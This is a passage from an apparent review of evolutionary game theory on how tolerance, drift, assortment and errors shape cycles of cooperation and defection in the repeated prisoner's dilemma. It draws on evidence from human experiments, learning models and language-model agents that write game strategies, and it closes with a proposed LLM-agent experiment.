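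ALLC ties with this resident, but a random draw from a continuous range of strategies has zero probability of producing ALLC. The proof therefore leaves out the tie that matters most for neutral invasion. In a finite population, even without ALLC, strategies that almost always cooperate earn nearly the same as the residents, so they can still spread by chance until the population is too lenient to keep defectors out.

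## When the spread of tolerance helps cooperation

In very long games with rare mistakes, replacing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation raises a population's average payoff from 2 to 4 a round. The change does lasting harm only if defectors then invade, and most of the gain comes before they can.

If y is TFT's share of the population and everyone else plays ALLC, the average payoff is 4 − 2y². A lone defector earns 5(1 − y), which exceeds this average once y falls below 21.9 per cent. As TFT's share falls from 100 per cent to this threshold, the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.90, achieving 95 per cent of the possible gain while the population can still keep defectors out. But selection continues to favour ALLC until TFT has almost gone, which leaves the population open to defectors.

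Even a population that defectors later take over doesn't necessarily earn less overall. If it spent half its time at ALLC and half at ALLD, it would average 2 a round, the same as if it had stayed at TFT.

The gain is much smaller if the reciprocators already recover well from mistakes, as WSLS players do, or if games are short and mistakes rare.

### Reciprocators that appear only when needed

Direct reciprocity normally depends on players being ready to retaliate, which a good person may not want to be. Pal and colleagues therefore asked whether a population could consist of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) most of the time and produce reciprocators only in an emergency.

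Their model starts with 99 ALLC players and one ALLD player, again with b = 5, c = 1, very long games and rare mistakes. While at least one defector is present, each offspring of an ALLC player adopts a rescue strategy with probability μ. Once the last defector has died, ALLC players produce only ALLC offspring. Defectors and rescuers never mutate. The process ends when everyone plays the same strategy.

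Selection is strong in this model, since a player who earns 1 more per round reproduces about 2.7 times as often. Without rescuers, the lone defector has a 65 per cent chance of taking over, according to Pal and colleagues' formula. Otherwise, its lineage dies out by chance.

Pal and colleagues tested whether each of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies could restore the ALLC population, and TFT did so most reliably. The next table uses the paper's payoff formulas to compare TFT with four other strategies. Firm-but-fair plays like TFT except that it cooperates after mutual defection.

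| Rescuer | Earns from ALLC | Earns from its own kind | ALLC earns from it | ALLD earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Firm-but-fair | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| WSLS | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Grudge | 4.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | 5 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Win-stay, lose-shift and Grudge can suppress defectors, but they exploit unconditional cooperators and often replace them. Anti-tit-for-tat cooperates with defectors in every round, and unconditional defectors took over more often when it was the rescuer than when there was no rescuer. Firm-but-fair was the only strategy that came close to tit-for-tat.

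### Why it helps that TFT does badly against itself

A strategy that rescues cooperation from defectors works well only if it disappears once they have gone. TFT does so because its players earn less from each other than ALLC players earn from either TFT or ALLC players. In this model, a single ALLC player remaining among 99 TFT players has an 86 per cent chance of taking over, and two have a 98 per cent chance. If firm-but-fair replaces TFT, a single ALLC player's chance is 63 per cent. Without mistakes, the chance would be only 1 per cent.

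Errors therefore make TFT useful as a temporary strategy, even though they undermine it as a permanent one. Pal and colleagues draw the same conclusion and contrast it with earlier work that treats errors as an obstacle to cooperation.

TFT's low payoff against itself also makes it weaker against defectors. TFT earns 4 from ALLC and 2 from TFT, while ALLD earns 5 from ALLC and nothing from TFT. TFT therefore does better than ALLD only if there is more than one TFT player for every two ALLC players. If TFT players earned the full 4 from each other, the threshold would be one for every four.

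To find the best compromise, Pal and colleagues considered an idealised rescuer that always cooperates with ALLC and always defects against ALLD, and varied its payoff against other rescuers. When mutation was rare, a high payoff worked best because the few rescuers had to withstand competition from defectors. As mutation became more frequent, the best payoff fell because rescuers were plentiful and the harder task was displacing them afterwards. At still higher mutation rates, the best payoff rose again.

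A search of 250,000 reactive strategies found that the best rescuers were always close to TFT, and at some mutation rates were exactly TFT. Among all memory-one strategies, the best rescuers cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after mutual defection. Their responses to the other two outcomes depended on the mutation rate.

Intermediate mutation rates (μ) gave the best results. If μ is too low, defectors spread faster than ALLC players can produce rescuers. If μ is too high, nearly all offspring of ALLC players become rescuers as long as any defector survives, so the last ALLC player may die before the last defector does. The population then ends up with only TFT players.

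Pal and colleagues also let rescuers produce ALLC offspring once the defectors had died out. The population then always returns to ALLC, whether or not selection favours the rescuers over ALLC. Under this rule, a strategy that cooperates only after successfully exploiting someone did slightly better than TFT, as long as μ was not too high.

TFT also worked best in other prisoner's dilemmas. In the stag hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, none of the 16 strategies reliably restored ALLC, because the strategies that eliminated the defectors often took over themselves. Grudge, for instance, eliminated the defectors at high mutation rates but usually remained in the population.

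### A constant supply of reciprocators

For very large populations, Pal and colleagues used a simpler model without an alarm. ALLC players turn into TFT players at a constant rate μ, whether or not there are any defectors. If x, y and z are the shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, the shares change as follows:

dx/dt = x(f₁ − f̄) − μx

dy/dt = y(f₂ − f̄) + μx

dz/dt = z(f₃ − f̄)

The payoffs are f₁ = b(x + y) − c for ALLC, f₂ = (b − c)(x + y/2) for TFT and f₃ = bx for ALLD, and f̄ is the average payoff in the population. The dynamics follow the replicator equation with an added flow from ALLC to TFT.

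Without defectors, TFT's share changes at a rate of x(μ − 2y²) for b = 5 and c = 1. Mutation adds TFT players and selection removes them, and the two balance when y = √(μ/2). Defectors can't invade if this share is at least 21.9 per cent, the threshold calculated at the start of this section. The mutation rate that keeps TFT exactly there is 2 × 0.219², or about 0.096. Pal and colleagues give the general formula:

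μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, this mutation rate is 5(1 − √1.0625) + 0.25 ≈ 0.096, and the population settles at 78.1 per cent ALLC and 21.9 per cent TFT. No other mutation rate gives ALLC a larger share at a stable mixture.

| Mutation rate μ | ALLC | TFT | ALLD | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45 per cent | 20 per cent | 34 per cent | 2.26 |
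| 0.05 | 55 per cent | 21 per cent | 24 per cent | 2.76 |
| 0.096 | 78 per cent | 22 per cent | 0 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 per cent | 0 | 2.00 |

Below the critical mutation rate, TFT players, ALLC players and defectors coexist. In this range, raising μ hardly changes TFT's share and mainly replaces defectors with ALLC players. Above the critical rate, raising μ only adds TFT players who aren't needed, and from μ = 2 onwards they make up the whole population.

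The critical rate is measured on the same scale as payoffs, where a strategy that earns 1 more than the average grows at a rate of 1, so it isn't a probability per birth. If payoffs affected reproduction a hundredth as much, the critical rate would also be a hundredth as high.

More than a fifth of this population retaliates permanently, so this isn't the unconditional cooperation that Pal and colleagues set out to stabilise. Only the version with an alarm can return to a population consisting only of unconditional cooperators (ALLC).

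### What the alarm has to detect

In the main version of the finite model, the alarm starts as soon as the first defector appears and stops as soon as the last one dies. Accidental defections by cooperators don't affect it. When Pal and colleagues delayed the alarm until there were 25 defectors among the 100 players, every rescuer did worse, and most made almost no difference. Only TFT still brought the chance of restoring ALLC close to 100 per cent.

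TFT was again the best rescuer when the alarm grew stronger with the number of defectors, and it did about as well as with an alarm that was either on or off.

False alarms are probably less dangerous than missed ones. In the large-population model, if the alarm never stopped, a population with a moderate mutation rate would carry some unnecessary TFT players but lose little of its payoff. If the alarm fails to go off, however, a single defector has a 65 per cent chance of taking over. If the alarm missed one invasion in 20 and rescue always succeeded otherwise, ALLC would have only an even chance of surviving 21 invasions.

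Pal and colleagues use ALLD as the challenger for simplicity. A player who defects only occasionally could also exploit ALLC, and may be harder to detect because its defections could look much like a cooperator's mistakes.

A more basic difficulty is how the alarm could evolve. While there are no defectors, ALLC players who have lost the ability to produce rescuers do just as well as those who have it, so they can spread by chance. TFT's capacity to retaliate can be lost in the same way when it goes unused. The model avoids this problem by fixing the mutation rule in advance.

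Selection may even oppose the alarm while defectors are present. A TFT offspring earns more than an ALLC offspring only if defectors outnumber TFT players by more than two to one. Below that ratio, parents who keep producing TFT offspring protect the population, but those offspring earn less than ALLC offspring would. The mechanism is therefore more plausible if something outside the evolving population maintains the alarm.

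### How drift can lead out of defection

Neutral newcomers can also help a population escape from defection. For example, when suspicious TFT drifts into a population of ALLD players, cooperators gain partners who return their cooperation.

García and van Veelen illustrate the next step with a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. At δ = 0.9, it earns 35 against a suspicious player and loses 1.9 against ALLD, as tit-for-two-tats does. Like TFT, it can invade once suspicious players make up about 5 per cent of the population, but it gains more than TFT above that share.

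ALLC can invade in this way too, spreading by selection in a population where nobody has yet cooperated. It also earns 35 from a suspicious player but loses 10 to ALLD, so suspicious players must make up at least 22 per cent of the population for it to spread.

A single mutant is more likely to open this route than the one from cooperation to defection. In a population of 100, one suspicious mutant in six has enough descendants at some point for TFT to invade, while one ALLC mutant in 78 has enough for ALLD to invade a TFT population.

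Suspicious TFT also makes large populations far more likely to escape ALLD than the three-strategy model implies. Selection opposes the first TFT players to appear among defectors, but it does not oppose suspicious TFT. Even among 100,000 defectors, about one suspicious mutant in 5,150 reaches the required 5 per cent. TFT would still have to arrive before the suspicious players disappeared.

When García and van Veelen simulated strategies of unlimited complexity, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the transitions between equilibria in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. These figures include transitions in both directions.

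Mistakes and complexity costs make it harder to escape from defection, because suspicious TFT then earns slightly less than ALLD. Van Veelen and García proved that with complexity costs ALLD has an invasion barrier against newcomers of any kind. No cooperative equilibrium in their model is safe from indirect invasions, so even a small cost favours defection. In a finite population, though, suspicious TFT can still drift in if its disadvantage is very small.

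Drift can benefit TFT in particular, because it can replace ALLC with TFT as easily as it can replace TFT with ALLC. In *Whence tit-for-tat?*, Crowley and Sargent (1996) simulated strategies made up of two interacting rules. They found that none was evolutionarily stable, but that TFT could dominate for a time if populations were larger and interactions longer. They identified drift among strategies that behave alike as the key mechanism.

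Crowley and Sargent suggest that TFT could matter in nature for simple organisms with little memory, in moderately large populations where defectors appear fairly often. They suggest it could also matter in populations under strong kin or group selection, where cooperators tend to benefit other cooperators.

### When like meets like

In the models so far, players meet at random. In many real populations, individuals meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance, for example because offspring stay near their parents. Biologists call this assortment. Suppose each player meets someone with the same strategy with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

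A little assortment makes it much easier for TFT to spread among defectors. At δ = 0.9, a rare TFT player meets another TFT player with probability a and earns 40, and otherwise loses 1, so TFT spreads if a exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. Above that threshold, TFT no longer needs to reach a minimum share of the population by chance before it can spread.

Assortment also protects populations that have become tolerant, because defectors play some of their games against each other instead of exploiting cooperators. The next table shows how many TFT players a mixture of TFT and ALLC needs to keep ALLD from invading when games average ten rounds and nobody makes mistakes.

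| Assortment a | TFT players needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 20 per cent | None |

Once a exceeds c/b, ALLC can resist ALLD without any reciprocators. This condition is the donation game's version of Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, and it holds for games of any length.

Repetition, however, lets other defectors recognise each other. A player can open with defection, then cooperate with anyone who also opened with defection and defect against everyone else. This player earns 36 from its own kind and 50 from ALLC, so it can invade ALLC unless a is above 71 per cent. For games of any expected length, the threshold is c/(b − δ(b − c)), which falls to 33 per cent for games that average two rounds and to 20 per cent for a single round. Unconditional cooperation is therefore most secure if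 assortment is strong and games are short.

van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, studied the combination of repetition and assortment with every strategy that a finite automaton can play. Without assortment, their populations kept moving between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. The cause was indirect invasion. With only a small amount of assortment, cooperation reached high levels, and the players who sustained it were mostly reciprocators.

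In the Max Planck Society press release *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), García recommends "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" for human cooperation. According to the release, too much repetition can reduce cooperation if assortment is already strong, because reciprocity can protect defectors as well as cooperators.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose the residents cooperate with each other every second round and permanently stop cooperating with anyone who departs from this pattern, even by cooperating too often. In a very long game, they earn 2 a round from each other. A rare ALLC player earns 4 a round with its own kind but loses 1 a round with the residents. Its average is 5a − 1, so it can invade only if a exceeds 60 per cent. In a one-round game, ALLC could invade a population of defectors once a exceeded 20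 per cent.

### Cooperators among extortioners

Networks can have a similar effect to assortment because players interact only with their neighbours. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) examined ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS and an extortionate strategy on networks of 10,000 to a million players. An extortioner responds to cooperation so that its gains exceed the other player's by a fixed percentage.

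The result depended on how players changed their strategies. When players on a square grid imitated neighbours with higher payoffs, ALLC always died out. WSLS took over if the benefit was more than about 2.4 times the cost. In a narrow range below that, WSLS coexisted with ALLD. At still lower benefits, WSLS, ALLD and TFT all coexisted, as WSLS displaced TFT, TFT displaced ALLD and ALLD displaced WSLS.

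Szolnoki and Perc then let each player consider a randomly chosen strategy and adopt it if it would probably earn more against the current neighbours. Players could therefore choose a strategy that nobody nearby was using. At low benefits, all five strategies now coexisted. ALLD first formed clusters among WSLS players. Among defectors, TFT players and extortioners earn the same as the defectors do, so both drifted into these clusters. ALLC could then spread among the extortioners.

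The payoffs explain this last step. If b = 2, c = 1 and extortioners take 1.5 times as much as their partners, an ALLC player earns 0.75 a round from an extortioner, while two extortioners earn nothing from each other. A player surrounded by extortioners therefore gains by switching to ALLC. Among defectors, the same switch would lower the player's payoff by 1 a round for each neighbour. ALLC succeeds only temporarily in any one place, because defectors and WSLS players can exploit the new cooperators, but the sequence keeps restarting elsewhere.

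WSLS takes over on regular networks under either rule at the higher benefit in the running example (b = 5, c = 1). On a network where a few players have far more neighbours than the rest, all five strategies coexist under the second rule at every benefit tested. Szolnoki and Perc argue that this way of changing strategies is an integral part of human behaviour, but the three works they cite for it are theoretical.

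## Evidence from people, learning algorithms and language models

The cycles described so far come from equations and simulations. To observe one in a real population, researchers would have to see reciprocators become more tolerant over time and defectors then spread because of it. Most experiments instead measure how common each strategy is after people have had an hour or so to learn the game. These experiments can show that tolerant players exist and how much they earn, but not how those players became common.

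### Inferring strategies in games without errors

Economists usually infer people's strategies from their moves. They list candidate strategies and assume that each person uses one throughout, apart from occasional lapses. They then calculate which mixture of strategies makes the observed moves most probable.

This method can distinguish ALLC from TFT only in rounds that follow a partner's defection. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) estimated that people departed from their strategies in 5 per cent of choices in an experiment without imposed errors. At that rate, one act of cooperation after a partner's defection multiplies the odds that a player is using ALLC rather than TFT by about 17.

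The best-known data on games without errors come from a 2011 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. Each of the 266 participants played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a continuation probability of 1/2 or 3/4. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 points and the cooperator 12. Each player earned 25 if both defected and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment, if both cooperated. Fudenberg and colleagues re-estimated which of 11 candidate strategies participants used in the later games. In the table, "lenient" strategies retaliate only after two or three defections.

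| Continuation probability | Reward for mutual cooperation | ALLC | Lenient strategies | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 7 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0 | 4 per cent | 6 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 1/2 | 48 | 1 per cent | 21 per cent | 24 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0 | 11 per cent | 23 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0 | 22 per cent | 21 per cent | 11 per cent |
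| 3/4 | 48 | 2 per cent | 14 per cent | 55 per cent | 0 |

ALLC hardly appears, but its estimated share depends heavily on the list of candidate strategies. For a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 3/4, the estimate fell from 30 per cent with six candidates to zero with 11. Two strategies missing from the shorter list, tit-for-two-tats and a version of TFT that retaliates twice, accounted for 57 per cent of players in the second analysis. The longer list may not explain the whole change, because the two analyses used slightly different sets of games and the 30 per cent estimate had a standard error of 12 percentage points.

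The treatment in the last row comes closest to the conditions for neutral drift, since nobody seems to have played ALLD and most people cooperated. ALLC's 2 per cent share is at most weak evidence against drift, because there were so few defections that it is hard to tell who would have tolerated one. A few dozen games may also be too short a time for drift to matter.

### People's strategies when moves go wrong

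Two people who always try to cooperate have no defections to respond to unless a move goes wrong. If games average eight rounds and one move in eight goes wrong, each person has about 0.9 opportunities per game to respond to a partner's accidental defection, or 3.5 over four games.

Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people at Harvard for such games, with a continuation probability of 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8. Participants knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been changed, but not whether a partner's defection was intentional. No two people played more than one game together. The estimates below come from each person's last four games and include ALLC in the lenient share.

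| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | ALLC | All lenient strategies | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 0 | 18 per cent | 19 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3 per cent | 62 per cent | 6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 0 | 60 per cent | 9 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 4 | 1/8 | 6 per cent | 63 per cent | 7 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 82 per cent | 4 per cent | 5 per cent |
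| 4 | 0 | 24 per cent | 40 per cent | 14 per cent | 7 per cent |

At the highest benefit, ALLC's estimated share was 24 per cent without errors and between 0 and 6 per cent with them. In the models, errors give ALLC an advantage over TFT, so one would expect its share to be higher with errors. A likely explanation is that some of the 24 per cent were reciprocators whose partners rarely defected. However, the standard error was 10 points, and different people took part in each treatment.

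Leniency itself is much better established, because players' moves show it directly. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, people kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with an error rate of 1/8. Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

For players who remember only one round, the generosity limit with an error rate of 1/8 is about 24, 39 and 62 per cent at benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. At the same ratios, people overlooked 63, 67 and 66 per cent of first defections, but they overlooked repeated defections less often. When Fudenberg and colleagues added strategies that forgive at random, as GTFT does, most of the leniency still seemed to come from people who looked back more than one round.

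WSLS received no weight in any of the four payoff treatments, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. Human populations may therefore lack the protection against ALLC that WSLS provides in the models.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the experiment, from a 2016 project led by Colin Camerer. The replication counted as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This makes the experiment more credible but provides little evidence about the shares of individual strategies.

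### What leniency earned

Fudenberg and colleagues also calculated what each strategy would earn against the estimated mixture of players. The table gives points per game for an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim, but only after three rounds with a defection | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
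| TFT | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| WSLS | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| ALLD | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

Moderately lenient strategies did well, but ALLC earned less than TFT at every ratio, including 21 per cent less at a ratio of 2 and 3 per cent less at a ratio of 4. If people had moved towards the highest-earning strategies, they would have become somewhat more tolerant than TFT but would not have adopted ALLC.

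The result would have been different in a population of only TFT players. At a ratio of 4, a lone ALLC player there would earn about 36.8 points per game and the residents 30.5. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that ALLC can invade TFT at every ratio except 1.5. In the laboratory, though, 23 per cent of players at the highest ratio always defected, which reduced ALLC's payoff. Many of the others were already lenient enough to avoid long series of retaliation, which removed much of ALLC's advantage.

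Those defectors survived even though they earned 29 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who never try cooperating don't find out that it pays. At a ratio of 4, 16 per cent of participants defected in more than 85 per cent of all rounds, and meeting a cooperator did not make them more likely to cooperate in the next game. Human populations may therefore contain a supply of defectors that learning removes only slowly. In the models, such a supply is one of the things that limit ALLC.

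According to the last row of the table, opening with a defection and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people actually used at ratios of 2.5 and 4. At a ratio of 2, the best exploitative strategy of this kind would have earned about 5 per cent more. Leniency had thus made exploitation, the next step of the cycle, profitable, but nobody seems to have tried it. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes and most people played around 11 games, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would eventually have done so.

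### Two players who learn from small samples

Learning can produce cycles even without births, deaths or a population. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, modelled two players who repeatedly choose between ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Each player keeps a score for every strategy. After observing a number of the other's choices, the player shrinks the old scores by a fraction λ, so that recent observations count for more, and adds the average payoff each strategy would have earned against those choices. The player then chooses strategies at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen.

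Galla used the same payoffs and complexity cost for TFT as Bladon and colleagues. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a player whose partner always chose TFT would end up choosing ALLC about 2.2 times as often as TFT, and ALLD almost never. Against a partner who always chose ALLC, the player would choose ALLD nearly every time.

If each player sees very many choices before updating, the outcome depends on how fast players forget old observations. In Galla's calculations, very slow forgetting led to a state near ALLD. With somewhat faster forgetting, a cycle also became possible. With still faster forgetting, the players could settle on a stable mixture, which was close to TFT and ALLC when forgetting was just fast enough to allow it. Players who remember almost nothing choose nearly at random.

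With λ = 0.01 and only ten observed choices per update, the players' shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD kept rising and falling around the mixture that large samples would have produced. Chance made some samples misleading, and when one player responded to a misleading sample, the other responded to that change. Samples 100 times larger would make the swings about a tenth as wide.

This supports the idea that the cycle doesn't require biological evolution, but it isn't evidence of neutral invasion. The model deducts from TFT's payoff, which already favours ALLC, so ALLC doesn't need chance to spread. Galla's players also see each other's strategies, whereas real players usually see only moves. The results come from calculations and simulations, and Galla did not fit the model to the behaviour of real learners.

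### Selection among strategies written by language models

Language models can choose moves or write whole strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), an earlier paper led by Willis, researchers told models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them describe a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in words. A model then turned each description into a program, so researchers can check what a strategy does before they put it through selection.

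*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models, each of which produced 25 strategies for each combination of instruction and prompt style. The games lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Selection followed a Moran process that began with 12 agents, four of each attitude, and continued until one attitude had taken over. For every match, each agent used a strategy drawn at random from those with its attitude. The table shows the results for the simplest prompt, over 500 runs per condition.

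| Model | "Cooperative" strategies' cooperation with aggressive ones | Takeovers without errors: aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Takeovers with 10 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 per cent | 2, 49, 49 per cent | 24, 40, 36 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 per cent | 2, 49, 48 per cent | 20, 39, 41 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 per cent | 14, 42, 45 per cent | 31, 35, 34 per cent |
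| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 per cent | 2, 53, 45 per cent | 14, 47, 39 per cent |

The strategies labelled cooperative were mostly reciprocators. They cooperated with each other in at least 99 per cent of moves, but they cooperated with aggressive strategies only about as often as the aggressive strategies cooperated with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two rates were 29.8 and 29.7 per cent. As a result, aggressive strategies earned almost no more than their cooperative partners in these matches. For the same model, both sides had an average payoff of 1.89.

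The experiment therefore doesn't test whether unconditional cooperators spread. The closest case to exploitation came when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for a real-world scenario that didn't mention game theory. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.80 a round against cooperative ones, which earned 0.99. With the same payoffs, ALLD would earn 5 a round against ALLC, which would earn 0.

The results do contain a near-tie that allows drift. The neutral and cooperative strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated every type of opponent almost identically, and each attitude took over in about half the runs. A Moran process guarantees this even split once payoffs are equal, so the split is better evidence about the strategies that models write than about how real systems of agents would change.

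When one move in ten went wrong, aggressive strategies took over more often for every model and style of prompt. This fits the theory that mistakes harm reciprocators, though the experiment doesn't distinguish losses caused by retaliation from other effects of errors. The process also had no mutation, so once one attitude had taken over, no newcomer could arrive to exploit it and the later stages of the cycle couldn't occur.

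Willis and colleagues included mutation in their 2026 simulations of 512 users. Each user's model and general attitude each had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random, or about two or three changes per pass through the whole population. A user who changed in either way drew a new strategy to match. Defectors could therefore follow tolerant players in principle, but the simulations tracked models and attitudes in group dilemmas, not how strategies respond to defection. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models led to worse outcomes for the population in that study, whereas cooperative strategies kept their advantage in the two-player games with 12 agents. The difference could come from the type of game, the population size or the imitation rule.

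Zúñiga Bolívar also describes a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who ran evolutionary tournaments among GPT, Gemini and Claude models. They varied the chance that a game would end and collected 32,000 written explanations of moves. Google's models were more aggressive, and OpenAI's were more cooperative. Such differences could determine which assistants people adopt, but they are not evidence that tolerance spreads among reciprocators.

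*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) provides a closer parallel to neutral drift. Agents played assigned strategies in a group dilemma about sharing a restaurant bill, and imitated others after comparing payoffs. Two strategies always earned the same payoff, and their shares of the population rose and fell without either one winning. The agents followed their instructions without error, so the language model added little to what an ordinary simulation would have shown.

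Whether agents can inspect each other's strategies could matter more than which model runs them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines games in which players submit programs that can read one another. A reciprocator could then recognise ALLC before anyone had defected and treat it differently from TFT, so the two would no longer earn the equal payoffs that neutral invasion requires. But the paper models evolution with the replicator equation, which has no random drift. García and Traulsen think it unlikely that companies will fully disclose how their agents work, so most agents may have to judge each other by their moves, as people do.

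### An experiment on the full sequence

None of these studies follows a population as it moves from reciprocity to greater tolerance and then to defection. A fairly small experiment with language-model agents could do so. Twenty agents would play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Games would average ten rounds, and no agent would make mistakes. Nineteen agents would start with TFT and one with ALLC. After each set of games, one agent would copy another's strategy, with more successful agents more likely to be copied.

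In theory, the ALLC player's strategy should take over in one run out of 20, after 19 generations on average. A single defector would earn more than everyone else if at most five of the other 19 agents played TFT. ALLC should reach 15 players, leaving five TFT players, in about one run in 15, so 300 runs would produce around 20 populations in which a defector would earn the most.

The researchers would need to measure tolerance without disturbing the game. They could regularly play a copy of each agent against a scripted partner that defects, and leave the result out of the agent's payoff. Adding mistakes to the main game would also show which agents retaliate, but it would give ALLC an advantage over TFT, so the experiment would test selection instead of drift.

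Language models may also skew strategies in one direction when rewriting them. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes let the better half of a group of agents survive each generation and advise the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the newcomers' own tendencies could have caused these changes. It therefore adds a neutral condition without selection. In the experiment on tolerance, agents in this condition would copy others regardless of payoff. Half the runs should also start with one TFT player among 19 ALLC players. If only chance is at work, TFT and ALLC should take over equally often when starting from a single player. If the model tends to make strategies more forgiving, ALLC should take over more often.

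To test whether tolerance lets defection spread, the researchers could wait until 15 agents play ALLC and then, in a random half of the runs, change ten of them back to TFT. They would then add one defector to every population. If the theory is right, defection should spread much more often in the runs where all 15 agents still play ALLC. In further runs, newcomers could see only the moves of successful agents and write their own strategies to match. This would show whether the capacity to retaliate is lost through imitation as easily as the theory suggests.

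The scripted test is harder to run with people, because participants would notice a partner who suddenly behaves differently and might change how they play afterwards. Researchers could save the test for each person's last game and replace a few participants at a time with newcomers who have seen only their predecessors' moves. The experiment would need many groups, because the tolerant strategy should disappear by chance in most of them.
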